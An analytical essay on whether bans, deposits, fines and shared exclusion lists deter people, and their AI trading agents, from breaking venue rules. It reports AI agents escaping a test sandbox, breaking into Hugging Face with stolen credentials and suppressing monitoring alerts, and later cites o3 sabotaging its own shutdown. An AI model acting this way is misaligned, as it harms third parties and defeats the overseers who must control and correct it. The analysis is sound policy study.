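A rule that stops people from holding several accounts at once may not stop them from returning after a ban, and vice versa. If a broker allows each person one account at a time but keeps no list of bans, a banned customer has no account and therefore qualifies for a new one. A broker that keeps a record of every ban may still be serving someone with ten accounts, none of which has been used to break a rule yet.

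AI agents make it much easier to run many identities at once and to replace those that are banned. Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have as many electronic personas as they have time and energy to create. Agents largely remove that limit. An operator can start a hundred copies of an agent in minutes, each with its own key and writing style, and delete any that get caught.

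Douceur proved that, without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always present several identities, except under assumptions that no large network realistically meets. If a venue makes every applicant solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, an operator with a hundred times as much computing power can pass as a hundred applicants. If applicants can solve the puzzle at different times, even an ordinary computer can pass as a new applicant every hour. Letting existing users vouch for new ones doesn't solve this, because an operator with enough false identities to vouch for one newcomer can use them to vouch for any number.

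A venue therefore has to tie access to something harder to copy than an agent. Robinhood already admits agents only through verified customers' accounts, so a thousand copies of an agent still belong to one customer. On a blockchain where anyone can create a wallet, money may be the only scarce thing a venue can tie access to.

### What free new names cost everyone else

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a repeated game to work out what happens when anyone can start again under a new name. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each deals honestly or cheats. Two honest players get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1.

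After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under each name. But players can change names for free, and nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a newcomer or an existing player.

If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish only those who had cheated in the previous round. Everyone would then deal honestly and average 1 point a round. Free name changes undermine this cooperation, because a player can cheat for 2 points, change names, and be trusted as a newcomer in the next round.

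In theory, the players could deter all cheating by agreeing that a single act of it would end honest dealing for everyone. But a dropped internet connection can look like cheating, and one malicious player could bring down the whole market for fun. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that a small share of moves are mistakes, so in a large population somebody makes one in almost every round.

The arrangement that survives is what they call "paying your dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must stay honest anyway. With α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, it works like this:

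1. An established player cheats another and gets 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1 point.
2. The cheat takes a new name. There is a 10% chance that they leave before the next round and never pay any dues.
3. If established players cheated every newcomer, the cheat would expect to lose 1.71 points by coming back as one. This allows for the chance of leaving and for the chance of meeting another newcomer.
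4. Since 1.71 is more than the 1 point gained, established players can be more lenient. Cheating newcomers about 58% of the time is enough to make a name change unprofitable.

These dues also fall on honest newcomers. The average player loses about half a point over a stay that would otherwise be worth 10 points, or roughly 5%. In general, the average falls from 1 point a round to 1 − α/(2 − α). Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large and mistakes are rare. The loss grows with turnover, and would be about 14% if players stayed for only four rounds.

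These percentages depend on how much a cheat can gain. In the game, cheating earns only one extra point, the value of a single honest deal. The Ohio company that took $6,000 for unsafe chargers could gain much more than the profit on one honest sale. Deterring it from starting again would require far higher dues, which would also raise the cost to honest new sellers.

Friedman and Resnick found real examples of dues, the disadvantages newcomers face until they build a reputation. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. People who traded cards for the game Magic online expected a trader with no reputation to post their card first. Distrust of newcomers can do more harm in other settings. After an impostor deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, many members stopped posting. The group also began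 to check that newcomers were such parents, which discouraged some of them.

### Entry fees and permanent pseudonyms

An entry fee can replace distrust of newcomers as the deterrent to returning under a new name. Anyone who wants a new name has to pay again, so established players can take the risk of trusting newcomers. If all players were equally rich and stayed equally long, the venue could share the fees among them and nobody would lose overall.

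Because people aren't equally rich, a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep out all the poor ones. With α = 0.1 again, cheating gains 1 point and the cheat has a 10% chance of leaving before the next fee is due. If $1 is worth 1 point to a poor player but only a hundredth of a point to a rich one, the fee has to be above $111 to deter the rich player. A poor player can expect only 10 points from the whole stay and would refuse to pay more than $10.

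Friedman and Resnick mention that, instead of paying a fee, a player could post a bond and forfeit it if a central authority found misconduct. They saw an advantage in fees because many internet users distrusted such authorities. A bond suits an exchange or broker better than a fee because it already decides who has broken its rules. Honest customers also get their money back when they leave.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", a pseudonym that an intermediary issues only once to each person for a given "arena", such as one exchange or a group of them. In the paper's model, players distrust anyone without one. Those who use one can't shed their record, so others can trust them from the start, and the average payoff returns to 1 point a round whether players are rich or poor.

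The intermediary doesn't need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature, confirms that the applicant has not applied before, and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the applicant takes out and shows to others. The applicant should wait before using the pseudonym, or the intermediary could guess whose it is from the timing.

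The identity company behind a pseudonymous credential could tell a court who holds it, but this intermediary could not. A ban would last, but no one could collect a fine larger than the money the venue already held.

A personhood credential is a more recent version of the same idea. It shows that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential from that issuer, without revealing who they are. Making sure that nobody gets two is difficult. Friedman and Resnick don't solve this problem, because they assume that each player already has a key tied to their true identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offered no method either, and in practice somebody has to check applicants manually or in person, which can be slow and expensive. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one online persona.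 If all the parties took place at the same time, nobody could attend two.

### Ways around each remedy

| Remedy | How a banned operator could get around it | Who else it may hurt |
|---|---|---|
| One account per verified person, with a list of bans | Rent or steal someone else's identity | The person whose identity it was |
| Personhood credential | Buy one from someone who needs the money | People who lose theirs or can't attend a check |
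| Deposit | Pay it again, if cheating earns more | Honest customers with little money |
| Probation for new agents | Prepare spare accounts in advance | Honest newcomers |
| Sanctions that follow the operator to later agents | Use a nominee or a shell company | The operator's other customers |

Stolen identities are the most serious problem with strict bans. If a thief opens a brokerage account with a nurse's passport details and the thief's agent manipulates a share price, the broker will ban the nurse. She suffers more as more venues honour the ban, while the thief uses another passport. She would need a quick way to prove who she is and clear her name. The student who rented out an account for $200 is less innocent, but a lifetime ban would still be harsh for someone who knew nothing about the trades.

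If an issuer of personhood credentials replaces lost ones, a banned user can claim to have lost theirs and return with a new one. If it doesn't, an honest person who loses a phone could be shut out for life. Normally the issuer would cancel the old credential and carry its record over to the new one, but an issuer that signed the credential without seeing the user's pseudonym doesn't know which pseudonym to cancel. To keep banned users out, it seems the issuer must either learn a little more about users or let some honest people lose access.

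Leibo and colleagues also fear a market in which poor people sell their credentials to AIs. They suggest making credentials non-transferable, which would prevent a formal sale. It might not stop someone from keeping the credential and taking a monthly payment to approve whatever a stranger's agent asked for.

Probation is a form of dues in which the venue might, for example, limit a new agent to small orders for three months. This is tedious for a human cheat but little burden to an agent's operator, who can put a hundred agents through probation as easily as one. The operator could have each agent make small, honest trades in its own account, then cheat with one account at a time until each is banned. Such a Sybil attack makes re-entry unnecessary because the replacement identities already exist when the ban arrives. Probation therefore works better with a limit on accounts per person or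 a deposit for each account. Friedman and Resnick also found that making newcomers start with small stakes wastes more than letting established players profit from them, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

Leibo and colleagues suggest putting new agents on probation only if their operator has been sanctioned, or perhaps barring that operator from creating new agents at all. Honest newcomers would then avoid the delay. This would work only if the venue knew who operated each agent.

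They also describe a system in which agents inherit their creator's reputation. A blockchain could permanently record each agent's parent, and a sanctioned agent's "child" would have trouble finding anyone willing to supervise it. The definition of a parent matters a great deal. If bad reputation passed from one agent to everything built on the same code or model, thousands of people could suffer for a stranger's offence. Tying reputation to the operator is fairer, though it could still hurt a software firm's customers who had used its agents honestly.

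In one arrangement Leibo and colleagues describe, model providers would help enforce such sanctions by checking a register of them before serving an agent. A banned operator would then have trouble running a new agent on a commercial model, but could still run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### When a ban follows someone to other venues

A ban may be pointless if the banned person can do the same thing at another venue. CME Group has several rules against this. Under Rule 435, a suspended or expelled trader normally loses direct and indirect access to every exchange the group owns, so they can't move from its cattle futures to its oil futures or come back through a different broker. An expelled member must also give up any memberships they own in the group's exchanges within 30 days.

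Rule 432.V makes it an offence at CME to be expelled from another commodities or securities exchange, in the United States or abroad. CME can therefore punish the trader without proving the original misconduct again. Rule 442 also requires traders to tell CME immediately about any suspension elsewhere and any fine of more than $25,000.

CME also helps other venues find out about its bans. Rule 437 requires notice of each disciplinary decision in two online databases, one at CME Group and one at the National Futures Association, the US futures industry's self-regulator. The notice gives the trader's name, the rule they broke, the reason for the decision and the penalty. CME can also share information directly with exchanges and regulators it has agreements with.

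These rules have gaps that matter for customers with agents. Retail customers aren't members of a stock exchange, so the exchange can't expel them, and a broker closing an account doesn't count as action by an exchange. The customer with the $5,000 account could lose it for spoofing and begin trading futures the next week without committing an offence under Rule 432.V. The notices also identify people and firms, so a broker that searched for an agent's name would probably find nothing.

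Kalshi has said it will publish more of its disciplinary cases on a notices page, as CME Group does, according to Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself*. The politician's five-year suspension would probably not count as an expulsion under Rule 432.V, but he would have to report it if he traded at CME.

Gamblers who ban themselves from some venues can still bet at others when venues do not share exclusion lists. Many US states let people exclude themselves from casinos and betting apps. Self-exclusion is voluntary, but like a punitive ban, it depends on the next venue being able to recognise the person. Allyn (2026), in *He was banned by betting sites, and filed for bankruptcy*, reported on a man who relapsed on Kalshi. ReadWrite's *Kalshi Safeguards Face Self-Exclusion Questions* (2026) reports that the man, from Pennsylvania, lost more than $25,000 despite having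 excluded himself from major sportsbooks.

Associated Press' *Prediction Markets Say They're Different From Sportsbooks* (2026) describes two more people, a football coach and a tax accountant, who had formally excluded themselves from sportsbooks before they began trading on prediction markets. Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, so these men presumably did not need to hide theirs. A better identity check would not have stopped them, because Kalshi had no exclusion list to compare their names against.

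The gap exists partly because states regulate sportsbooks, whereas prediction markets answer to the CFTC, whose chairman claims exclusive authority over them. Kalshi, which had offered its own opt-out since March 2025, told Fortune (2026) that its protections were very similar to those of casinos and sportsbooks. That may be true of the options Kalshi gives its customers, but an opt-out on one platform doesn't help someone who signed up for exclusion on another.

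Some platforms have started to share self-exclusion lists. In April 2026 Kalshi became the first prediction market to join SelfExclude, which lets people block themselves from several platforms at once. DeFi Rate's *Responsible Trading Takes Center Stage as Prediction Market Safeguards Advance* notes that SelfExclude's usefulness depends on others joining, and that its website listed Polymarket and Robinhood as "coming soon". The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the prediction markets' programme would ever connect with the states' lists. Four fantasy-sports companies share a list that covers all 50 states (Linnehan, *idPair, DFS Operators Launch First 50-State National Self-Exclusion Program*). A Senate bill would require prediction markets to run self-exclusion programmes (Axios, *Kalshi announces steps to keep kids off prediction market*, 2026).

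Some organisations want punitive bans to apply across platforms too. In September 2026, five US sports leagues and their players' unions asked state regulators to make lifetime exclusion mandatory for bettors who threaten athletes (Tupikova, 2026, *Five US Leagues Ask 35 States to Ban Bettors Who Threaten Athletes*).

Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. CME publishes a decision only once it is final, after the trader has had a chance to contest it. A broker or an online shop, however, can close an account on suspicion, and if every competitor copied that decision, a customer might lose access to a whole industry without a hearing. Sharing a ban widely would be reasonable only if the person had a chance to appeal first. In the meantime, a banned operator could have an agent apply to every venue in turn and easily find any that don't use the shared list.

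### How often banned people return

Pennsylvania has some of the few published figures. Axios' *How Pennsylvania's self-ban program fails many problem gamblers* (2025) reports that more than 41,000 people had banned themselves from gambling there since 2006. In that time, the state recorded about 10,700 instances of self-banned people gambling or trying to, mostly in casinos.

These figures don't show that a quarter of them came back. One person may account for many of the instances, which would make the true share lower, and the figures omit anyone who went unnoticed, which would make it higher. The figures also include people a casino caught before they could bet. Pennsylvania's casinos face stiff penalties for letting excluded people play, so they have more reason to look for them than most online venues do.

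Self-excluded gamblers are also a poor guide to banned traders. They return because of an addiction, often against their own wishes, whereas an operator whose agent manipulates prices returns if doing so is profitable. There seem to be no comparable published figures for banned marketplace sellers, traders or operators of AI agents. Venues could produce some by comparing new applicants' documents, bank accounts and devices with those of closed accounts, but this would mostly identify people who had made little effort to hide.

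## Whether penalties deter the principal

Suppose a customer could make $2,000 by letting an agent spoof. Even a $100,000 fine may not deter them if the exchange rarely catches spoofers, if the customer has only $5,000, or if they can return under a new identity for $200.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published 1968) treats breaking the law as an economic choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money another way. A higher chance of conviction or a larger punishment makes the offence less attractive. A government can therefore deter the same offence with a small fine imposed often or a large one imposed rarely.

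Becker pointed out that large, rare fines seem to save money, because police and courts are expensive while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, a government could cut the chance of conviction almost to zero and keep the same deterrence by raising the fine.

A fine can't fully deter an offender who owns less than the fine. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and causes an accident for which they owe $100,000. They treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, because that is the most they can pay. Such people tend to take too little care and to take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

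Adding the cost of a new identity to these ideas gives a rough condition for deterrence. It is only an illustration, and neither Becker nor Shavell wrote it in this form. Breaking a rule does not pay when

g < p × [min(F, A) + min(V, k)]

Here "min" means the smaller of two amounts, and the letters stand for the following:

- g is the gain from the breach.
- p is the chance that the venue detects the breach and attributes it to the principal.
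- F is the fine.
- A is the principal's reachable assets.
- V is what continued access to the venue is worth to the principal.
- k is the cost of a new identity that would restore access.

A banned principal will buy a new identity if its price, k, is less than the value of access, V. The ban therefore costs the principal the smaller of k and V.

In the example, g is $2,000 and F is $100,000. Suppose the customer has a 10% chance of being caught and values access at $20,000. If the customer has $5,000 in reachable assets and can get a new identity for $200, being caught costs $5,200. The expected penalty is $520, which is less than g, so spoofing pays. A customer with $100,000 in reachable assets and no way to get a new identity would lose $120,000 if caught. The expected penalty would be $12,000, so spoofing would not pay.

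A larger fine would make no difference to the customer with $5,000. CME raised its maximum fine from $1 million to $5 million per violation in December 2016. A lawyer at Thompson Coburn questioned the need for the increase, since a panel could already fine $1 million for each violation. The higher limit might matter to a large trading firm, but most retail customers couldn't have paid the old maximum either.

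A ban the customer could not evade would be a stronger deterrent. If the customer with $5,000 had no way to return, the expected penalty would be $2,500, just enough to deter them. This assumes they value access at $20,000, which seems high for someone with a $5,000 account. If they valued it at $1,000, the expected penalty would be only $600.

In the original $5,000 example, the broker only closed the account, so the customer lost at most the $200 it cost to return. The spoofing would have been profitable even if the customer were sure to be caught.

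These figures apply if the customer has already withdrawn the $2,000 and nobody can recover it. If the money were still in the account, A would be $7,000 and the expected penalty $720. The condition also leaves out legal costs, shame and prison. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, as Shavell notes, but it is expensive for society, and prosecutors are unlikely to seek it over $2,000.

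### Twenty agents at once

An operator could run 20 of these agents, each with its own $5,000 and its own identity, and gain $40,000. If the venue had to catch each agent separately, the expected penalty would be 20 times $520, or $10,400, which is less than the gain.

If a record links all 20 agents to the operator, catching one exposes the rest. The operator escapes only if the venue misses every agent. The chance of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of exposure is about 88%. An exposed operator would lose the $100,000 in the accounts and pay $4,000 for 20 new identities. The expected loss is about $91,000, more than twice the gain. Linking just five agents would make the scheme slightly unprofitable.

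This result assumes the venue has an independent chance of catching each agent. Copies of one agent are likely to trade alike, so surveillance that misses one may miss them all. If the venue always caught either all 20 or none, the chance of exposure would stay at 10% and the expected penalty would fall back to $10,400. But 20 accounts that trade alike may be easier to notice than one.

The fine also has to grow with the size of the scheme. Sixty linked agents would gain $120,000, but a single $100,000 fine and 60 new identities would cost only $112,000. Fining the operator for each violation solves this, provided the operator can pay.

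An operator could make the money harder to reach by putting each agent in a separate company. New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), where an injured pedestrian sued a man who allegedly owned ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that splitting up the business this way was not enough to make him personally liable. If a court took the same view of an operator's companies, a venue might collect $5,000 from the company it caught and nothing from the other 19. CME would be in a better position, because its rules bind anyone for whose benefit a trade takes place.

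### Intent, carelessness and bad luck

The condition describes a principal who weighs up a breach in advance. Many principals whose agents break rules never make that choice. They fail to supervise the agent and save the time or money that supervision would have taken.

Suppose a firm can pay $1,400 a year for software that limits its agent's cancellations. The software lowers the yearly chance that the agent breaks a rule and the firm receives a $100,000 fine from 5% to 1%. A firm that could pay the full fine would save an average of $4,000 a year in fines, so it should buy the software. A firm with only $30,000 could lose no more than that, so it would save an average of $1,200 a year, which is less than the software costs.

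These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence standard, such as CME's duty to supervise, a firm that took proper care would owe nothing. If the software counted as proper care, buying it would save the poorer firm its entire expected fine of $1,500, more than the software's price. Shavell found that negligence can generally give people with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because taking care frees them from liability altogether.

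A negligence rule has drawbacks too. The exchange must decide what counts as proper care, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. A firm that meets this standard also doesn't pay for the harm its agent still causes, so it may use an agent even when the harm exceeds the benefit.

Penalties are much less effective at deterring a principal who could not have prevented the breach. Suppose a developer's faulty update makes a customer's agent spoof overnight, before anyone has reported the fault. Punishing the customer can't make them more careful, though it might persuade them to stop using agents or to choose a more reliable developer. Taking away the profits from the spoofing would be fairer than a fine, because the customer would lose only what they gained.

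It is reasonable to punish deliberate spoofing more severely than carelessness, but a venue often can't tell them apart. If the fine were $10,000 for carelessness and $100,000 for deliberate spoofing, a customer who intended to spoof could give the agent vague instructions, claim to have been careless, and expect to pay only $10,000.

### Certainty, severity and repeat offenders

Research on crime suggests that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews this research and discusses five studies he finds convincing. In one, young people in Florida faced much harsher punishment once they turned 18, but their offending barely changed. Another study examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious offence could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar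 people with one. The cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

The prospect of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows. In a field experiment Nagin describes, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. An operator who expects to be caught but can return for $200 has much less to fear.

Most of these studies concern street crime and prison, so their findings may not apply well to trading firms and fines. In the laboratory experiments in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen found that more severe punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in the chance of punishment. In Becker's theory, either result is possible, because people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, while those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of being caught.

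The case for better detection is stronger for agents than for street crime. Many of their principals couldn't pay a larger fine, so raising it wouldn't deter them. Detection may also be cheaper, because an exchange already records every order and doesn't need patrols. But punishment also requires tracing the breach to a principal, which is harder to improve. If a venue notices half of all breaches but can trace only a fifth of those to a principal, the chance of punishment is 10%.

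Evidence on financial advisers suggests that losing a job doesn't always keep offenders out of an industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of US advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. In an earlier version of the study, covering 2005 to 2015, they reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* gives a median settlement of $40,000 and a mean of $550,000, so a few settlements were far larger than the rest.

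These advisers did not need new identities, because other firms hired them despite their records. Someone in that position who is dismissed loses only some income and perhaps ends up in a worse job, which could be a much smaller loss than V. The same could be true of a trader whom one broker bans and another accepts.

In the study, prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This doesn't show that discipline fails, because they might have offended even more often without the threat of dismissal. Operators of trading agents may also find it easier to return than advisers do, since they need only an account rather than an employer.

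### Deposits and smaller gains

A deposit raises A directly, because the venue already holds the money. The deposit needed depends heavily on the chance of detection. The table shows how much the venue would need to be able to take from the customer who gains $2,000 and can return for $200 so that the customer just breaks even.

| Chance of being caught | Assets the venue must be able to take |
|---|---|
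| 5% | $39,800 |
| 10% | $19,800 |
| 25% | $7,800 |
| 50% | $3,800 |

With a 50% chance of detection, the $5,000 already in the account would be enough to deter the customer if the broker had the right to keep it. With a 10% chance, the customer would have to deposit almost $15,000 more.

Few retail customers would do that. The amount needed at a 10% chance of detection is more than eleven times the average balance in Robinhood's agent accounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that asset requirements exclude some people whose activity would do more good than harm. In his model, the best requirement is always lower than the harm a person could cause, because covering all of it would exclude too many of these people.

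A broker that could keep customers' deposits would profit from accusing them of spoofing, so someone else should decide whether a customer broke a rule. That would make each case more expensive.

Reducing the gain may be cheaper. If limits on the agent's trades kept the profit from spoofing to $500, a 10% chance of detection and about $4,800 in assets, which the existing account would cover, would be enough to deter the customer. However, strict limits would also reduce honest agents' profits.

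### Insurance

Compulsory insurance makes people pay in advance for harm they couldn't afford to pay for afterwards. Shavell considers someone who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they would pay $1,000 on average, although the expected harm is $10,000. If they had to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium would be $5,000, which would give them more reason to ask whether the activity was worth the risk.

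Insurance can also encourage care, but only if the insurer can observe it. In the same example, reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points would save the uninsured person $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover, it would cut the premium by $500 if the insurer knew about it. If the insurer couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones, it would charge both the same premium, and the insured person would have less reason to be careful than if they were uninsured.

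An insurer could fairly easily check which model an agent runs on and whether its software limits cancellations. Checking whether the customer reads the agent's warnings would be much harder. Insurance might therefore encourage customers to install safeguards while making them less attentive.

Insurance would do little to stop people who intend to break the rules. Insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers it. Insurance would be more useful for compensating traders whom an agent harms by accident. Premiums could be high, because thousands of agents running on the same model might fail on the same day, and an insurer would have to be able to pay all the claims at once.

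### Unpaid fines at CME

Under CME Group's Rule 444, anyone who fails to prove by the deadline that they have paid a fine, disgorgement or restitution loses direct and indirect access to all of the group's markets until they pay. They also lose any trading rebates, and CME can impose further sanctions for disobeying an order.

Making access conditional on payment helps CME collect fines from traders whose money it cannot otherwise reach. A trader who values access at $20,000 would pay a $15,000 fine to keep it, but would ignore a $100,000 fine and leave. CME could collect more from such a trader by imposing a smaller fine. But a smaller fine would be a weaker deterrent to traders whose assets CME can reach, and fining people less because they had hidden their money would be hard to justify.

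Rule 444 costs CME very little. It mainly burdens traders who want to pay their penalties but can't, and who may never regain access. A trader who can return under a new identity for $200 has no reason to pay.

The rule also allows CME to hold a firm liable for its employees' unpaid fines. This gives the firm a reason to supervise staff who run agents and stops it from avoiding liability by leaving fines with employees who can't pay them. The rule doesn't mention a customer's outside software supplier, so a fine on a supplier with few assets could still go unpaid.

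### Making brokers and developers pay

Another way to raise A is to make a richer party liable as well. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the person who causes the harm. Brokers partly fit this description, since they usually have more money than their customers and can block an order before it reaches the exchange. A broker that had to pay its customers' unpaid fines would have a reason to watch those customers' agents closely.

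A broker would also have a reason to turn customers away. It earns little from an account with $1,700 in it, so even a small risk of a $40,000 fine could make the account unprofitable. Some brokers would charge everyone who used an agent, and others would ban agents.

Liability could even lower the chance of detection, because a broker that had to pay whenever it discovered a customer's spoofing might prefer not to look. Regulators can reduce this problem by penalising brokers for poor surveillance instead of for every breach, as FINRA did when it fined Robinhood for failing to detect manipulation. A broker that finds and reports a breach then faces less risk of a penalty than one that overlooks it.

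Developers, unlike their customers, can change the model. Suppose a fault in a model makes agents spoof in 10,000 accounts, and each agent takes $2,000 from other traders. The total harm is $20 million, but no customer has much reason to pay for a repair. A developer liable for even a tenth of the harm would have $2 million at stake, so it would probably test the model more thoroughly before release and correct the fault quickly.

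Developer liability makes much less sense when a customer deliberately instructs an agent to spoof. The developer may be unable to tell a spoofer from an honest market maker, since both place and cancel many orders. To protect itself, it might refuse to let its models trade. Customers who expected the developer to pay would also have less reason to supervise their agents. Someone who publishes a model's weights no longer controls the model, so liability couldn't make them repair existing copies, though it could discourage them from publishing.

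A sensible compromise would make developers liable for faults they could have found or corrected and leave customers liable for their instructions. The logs would often show whether a fault or an instruction caused a breach, although a faulty model and a vague instruction could both contribute.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was running the test on its own system, so it was the agents' principal, operator and developer.

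This case is almost the opposite of the $5,000 account. OpenAI itself announced the break-in on 21 July, so nobody had to work out whose agents they were. OpenAI is easy to find, has a lot to lose, and could not realistically abandon its identity for $200.

OpenAI faced several demands because it was easy to find. Hugging Face asked for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full records, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing. Fifteen states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

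In September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed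 reports on the incident.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If each customer whom OpenAI allegedly deceived about its safety counted as a violation, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

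Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and does not allege that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The gain from the alleged breach was therefore whatever OpenAI saved by testing with weaker safeguards. Both that saving and the profit he wants OpenAI to give up are hard to measure. A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests might work better than a fine, because the court could require particular safeguards without calculating the gain. But the judge would have to know which safeguards work, and OpenAI's own researchers may not be sure.

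The chance of detection also depends on what OpenAI discloses. Hugging Face could notice an intrusion into its own servers, but outsiders may never learn of incidents that stay inside OpenAI's systems. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. He also relies on some of its disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If companies expect regulators to use such reports against them, they may publish fewer. To encourage disclosure, the penalty for concealing an incident would have to be considerably larger than the penalty for reporting it.

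## Whether penalties can work on the agent itself

A fine on the customer can't prevent a breach that the customer had no way to foresee. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues argue that the law therefore needs a way to penalise agents directly, as well as the people who use them. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that some agents respond to penalties and others don't, possibly because of what they were prompted to do.

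### Why an agent might respond to a fine

Arbel and colleagues build their argument on five premises:

1. Principals cannot fully control their agents.
2. Agents pursue goals, which may differ from their principals' goals.
3. Pursuing a goal takes resources.
4. A competent agent will avoid conduct that is likely to cost it those resources.
5. This works only if the loss falls on the agent that misbehaved.

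A hypothetical about a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage is meant to support the premise about control. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all day, but the employee can prevent the crime by not committing it, so the law punishes the employee too. Similarly, a customer who reviewed every decision an agent made would lose most of the benefit of using one.

An agent's goals come from its training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and nobody controls or even sees all three. Arbel and colleagues use "goal" behaviourally, so an agent that tries a second route when the first fails is pursuing a goal, whether or not it is conscious.

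An agent needs money, permissions and above all computing power, without which it can't run. Arbel and colleagues call this the "resource constraint thesis". A fine can deter an agent that doesn't fear it, as long as the agent predicts that the fine would leave it less able to finish its task.

Even an agent that reasoned this way might break the rules, because the condition for deterring a principal also applies to an agent. With a 10% chance of getting caught, spoofing would still be profitable on average for the agent with the $5,000 account, even if the penalty were the whole balance. The agent also has no house or job to lose.

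### Thin and thick identity

A broker that knows which customer's agent sent an order has established thin identity, because it can tie the action to a human principal. Thick identity requires sorting AI systems into separate units that last over time, that outsiders can recognise, and that each have stable, coherent goals. To deter the agent itself, the broker would also have to know where that agent ends and another begins.

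Arbel and colleagues explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law has to punish them both.

An agent might or might not treat the survival of a copy as its own survival. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the machine held the only copy of them. This may mean that some models treat a surviving copy as a reason to accept shutdown, though they might simply have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.

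### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Its founders would have to disclose the owners, so it would differ from the memberless companies that Bayern described. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

Suppose the customer with the trading agent formed an A-corp and put the $5,000 into it. The A-corp would work roughly as follows:

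1. The customer gives a managing agent a private key, with which it can do anything the company may lawfully do.
2. The manager issues another agent a limited certificate, such as permission to buy up to $300 of energy shares.
3. That agent attaches the certificate to its order.
4. The broker checks the certificate against a national registry, which holds the company's public keys and can also record what each agent may do.
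5. If the order breaks the law, the company pays. It can't plead that the agent disobeyed the manager.

Without a valid certificate, an act would not count as the company's. The broker would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

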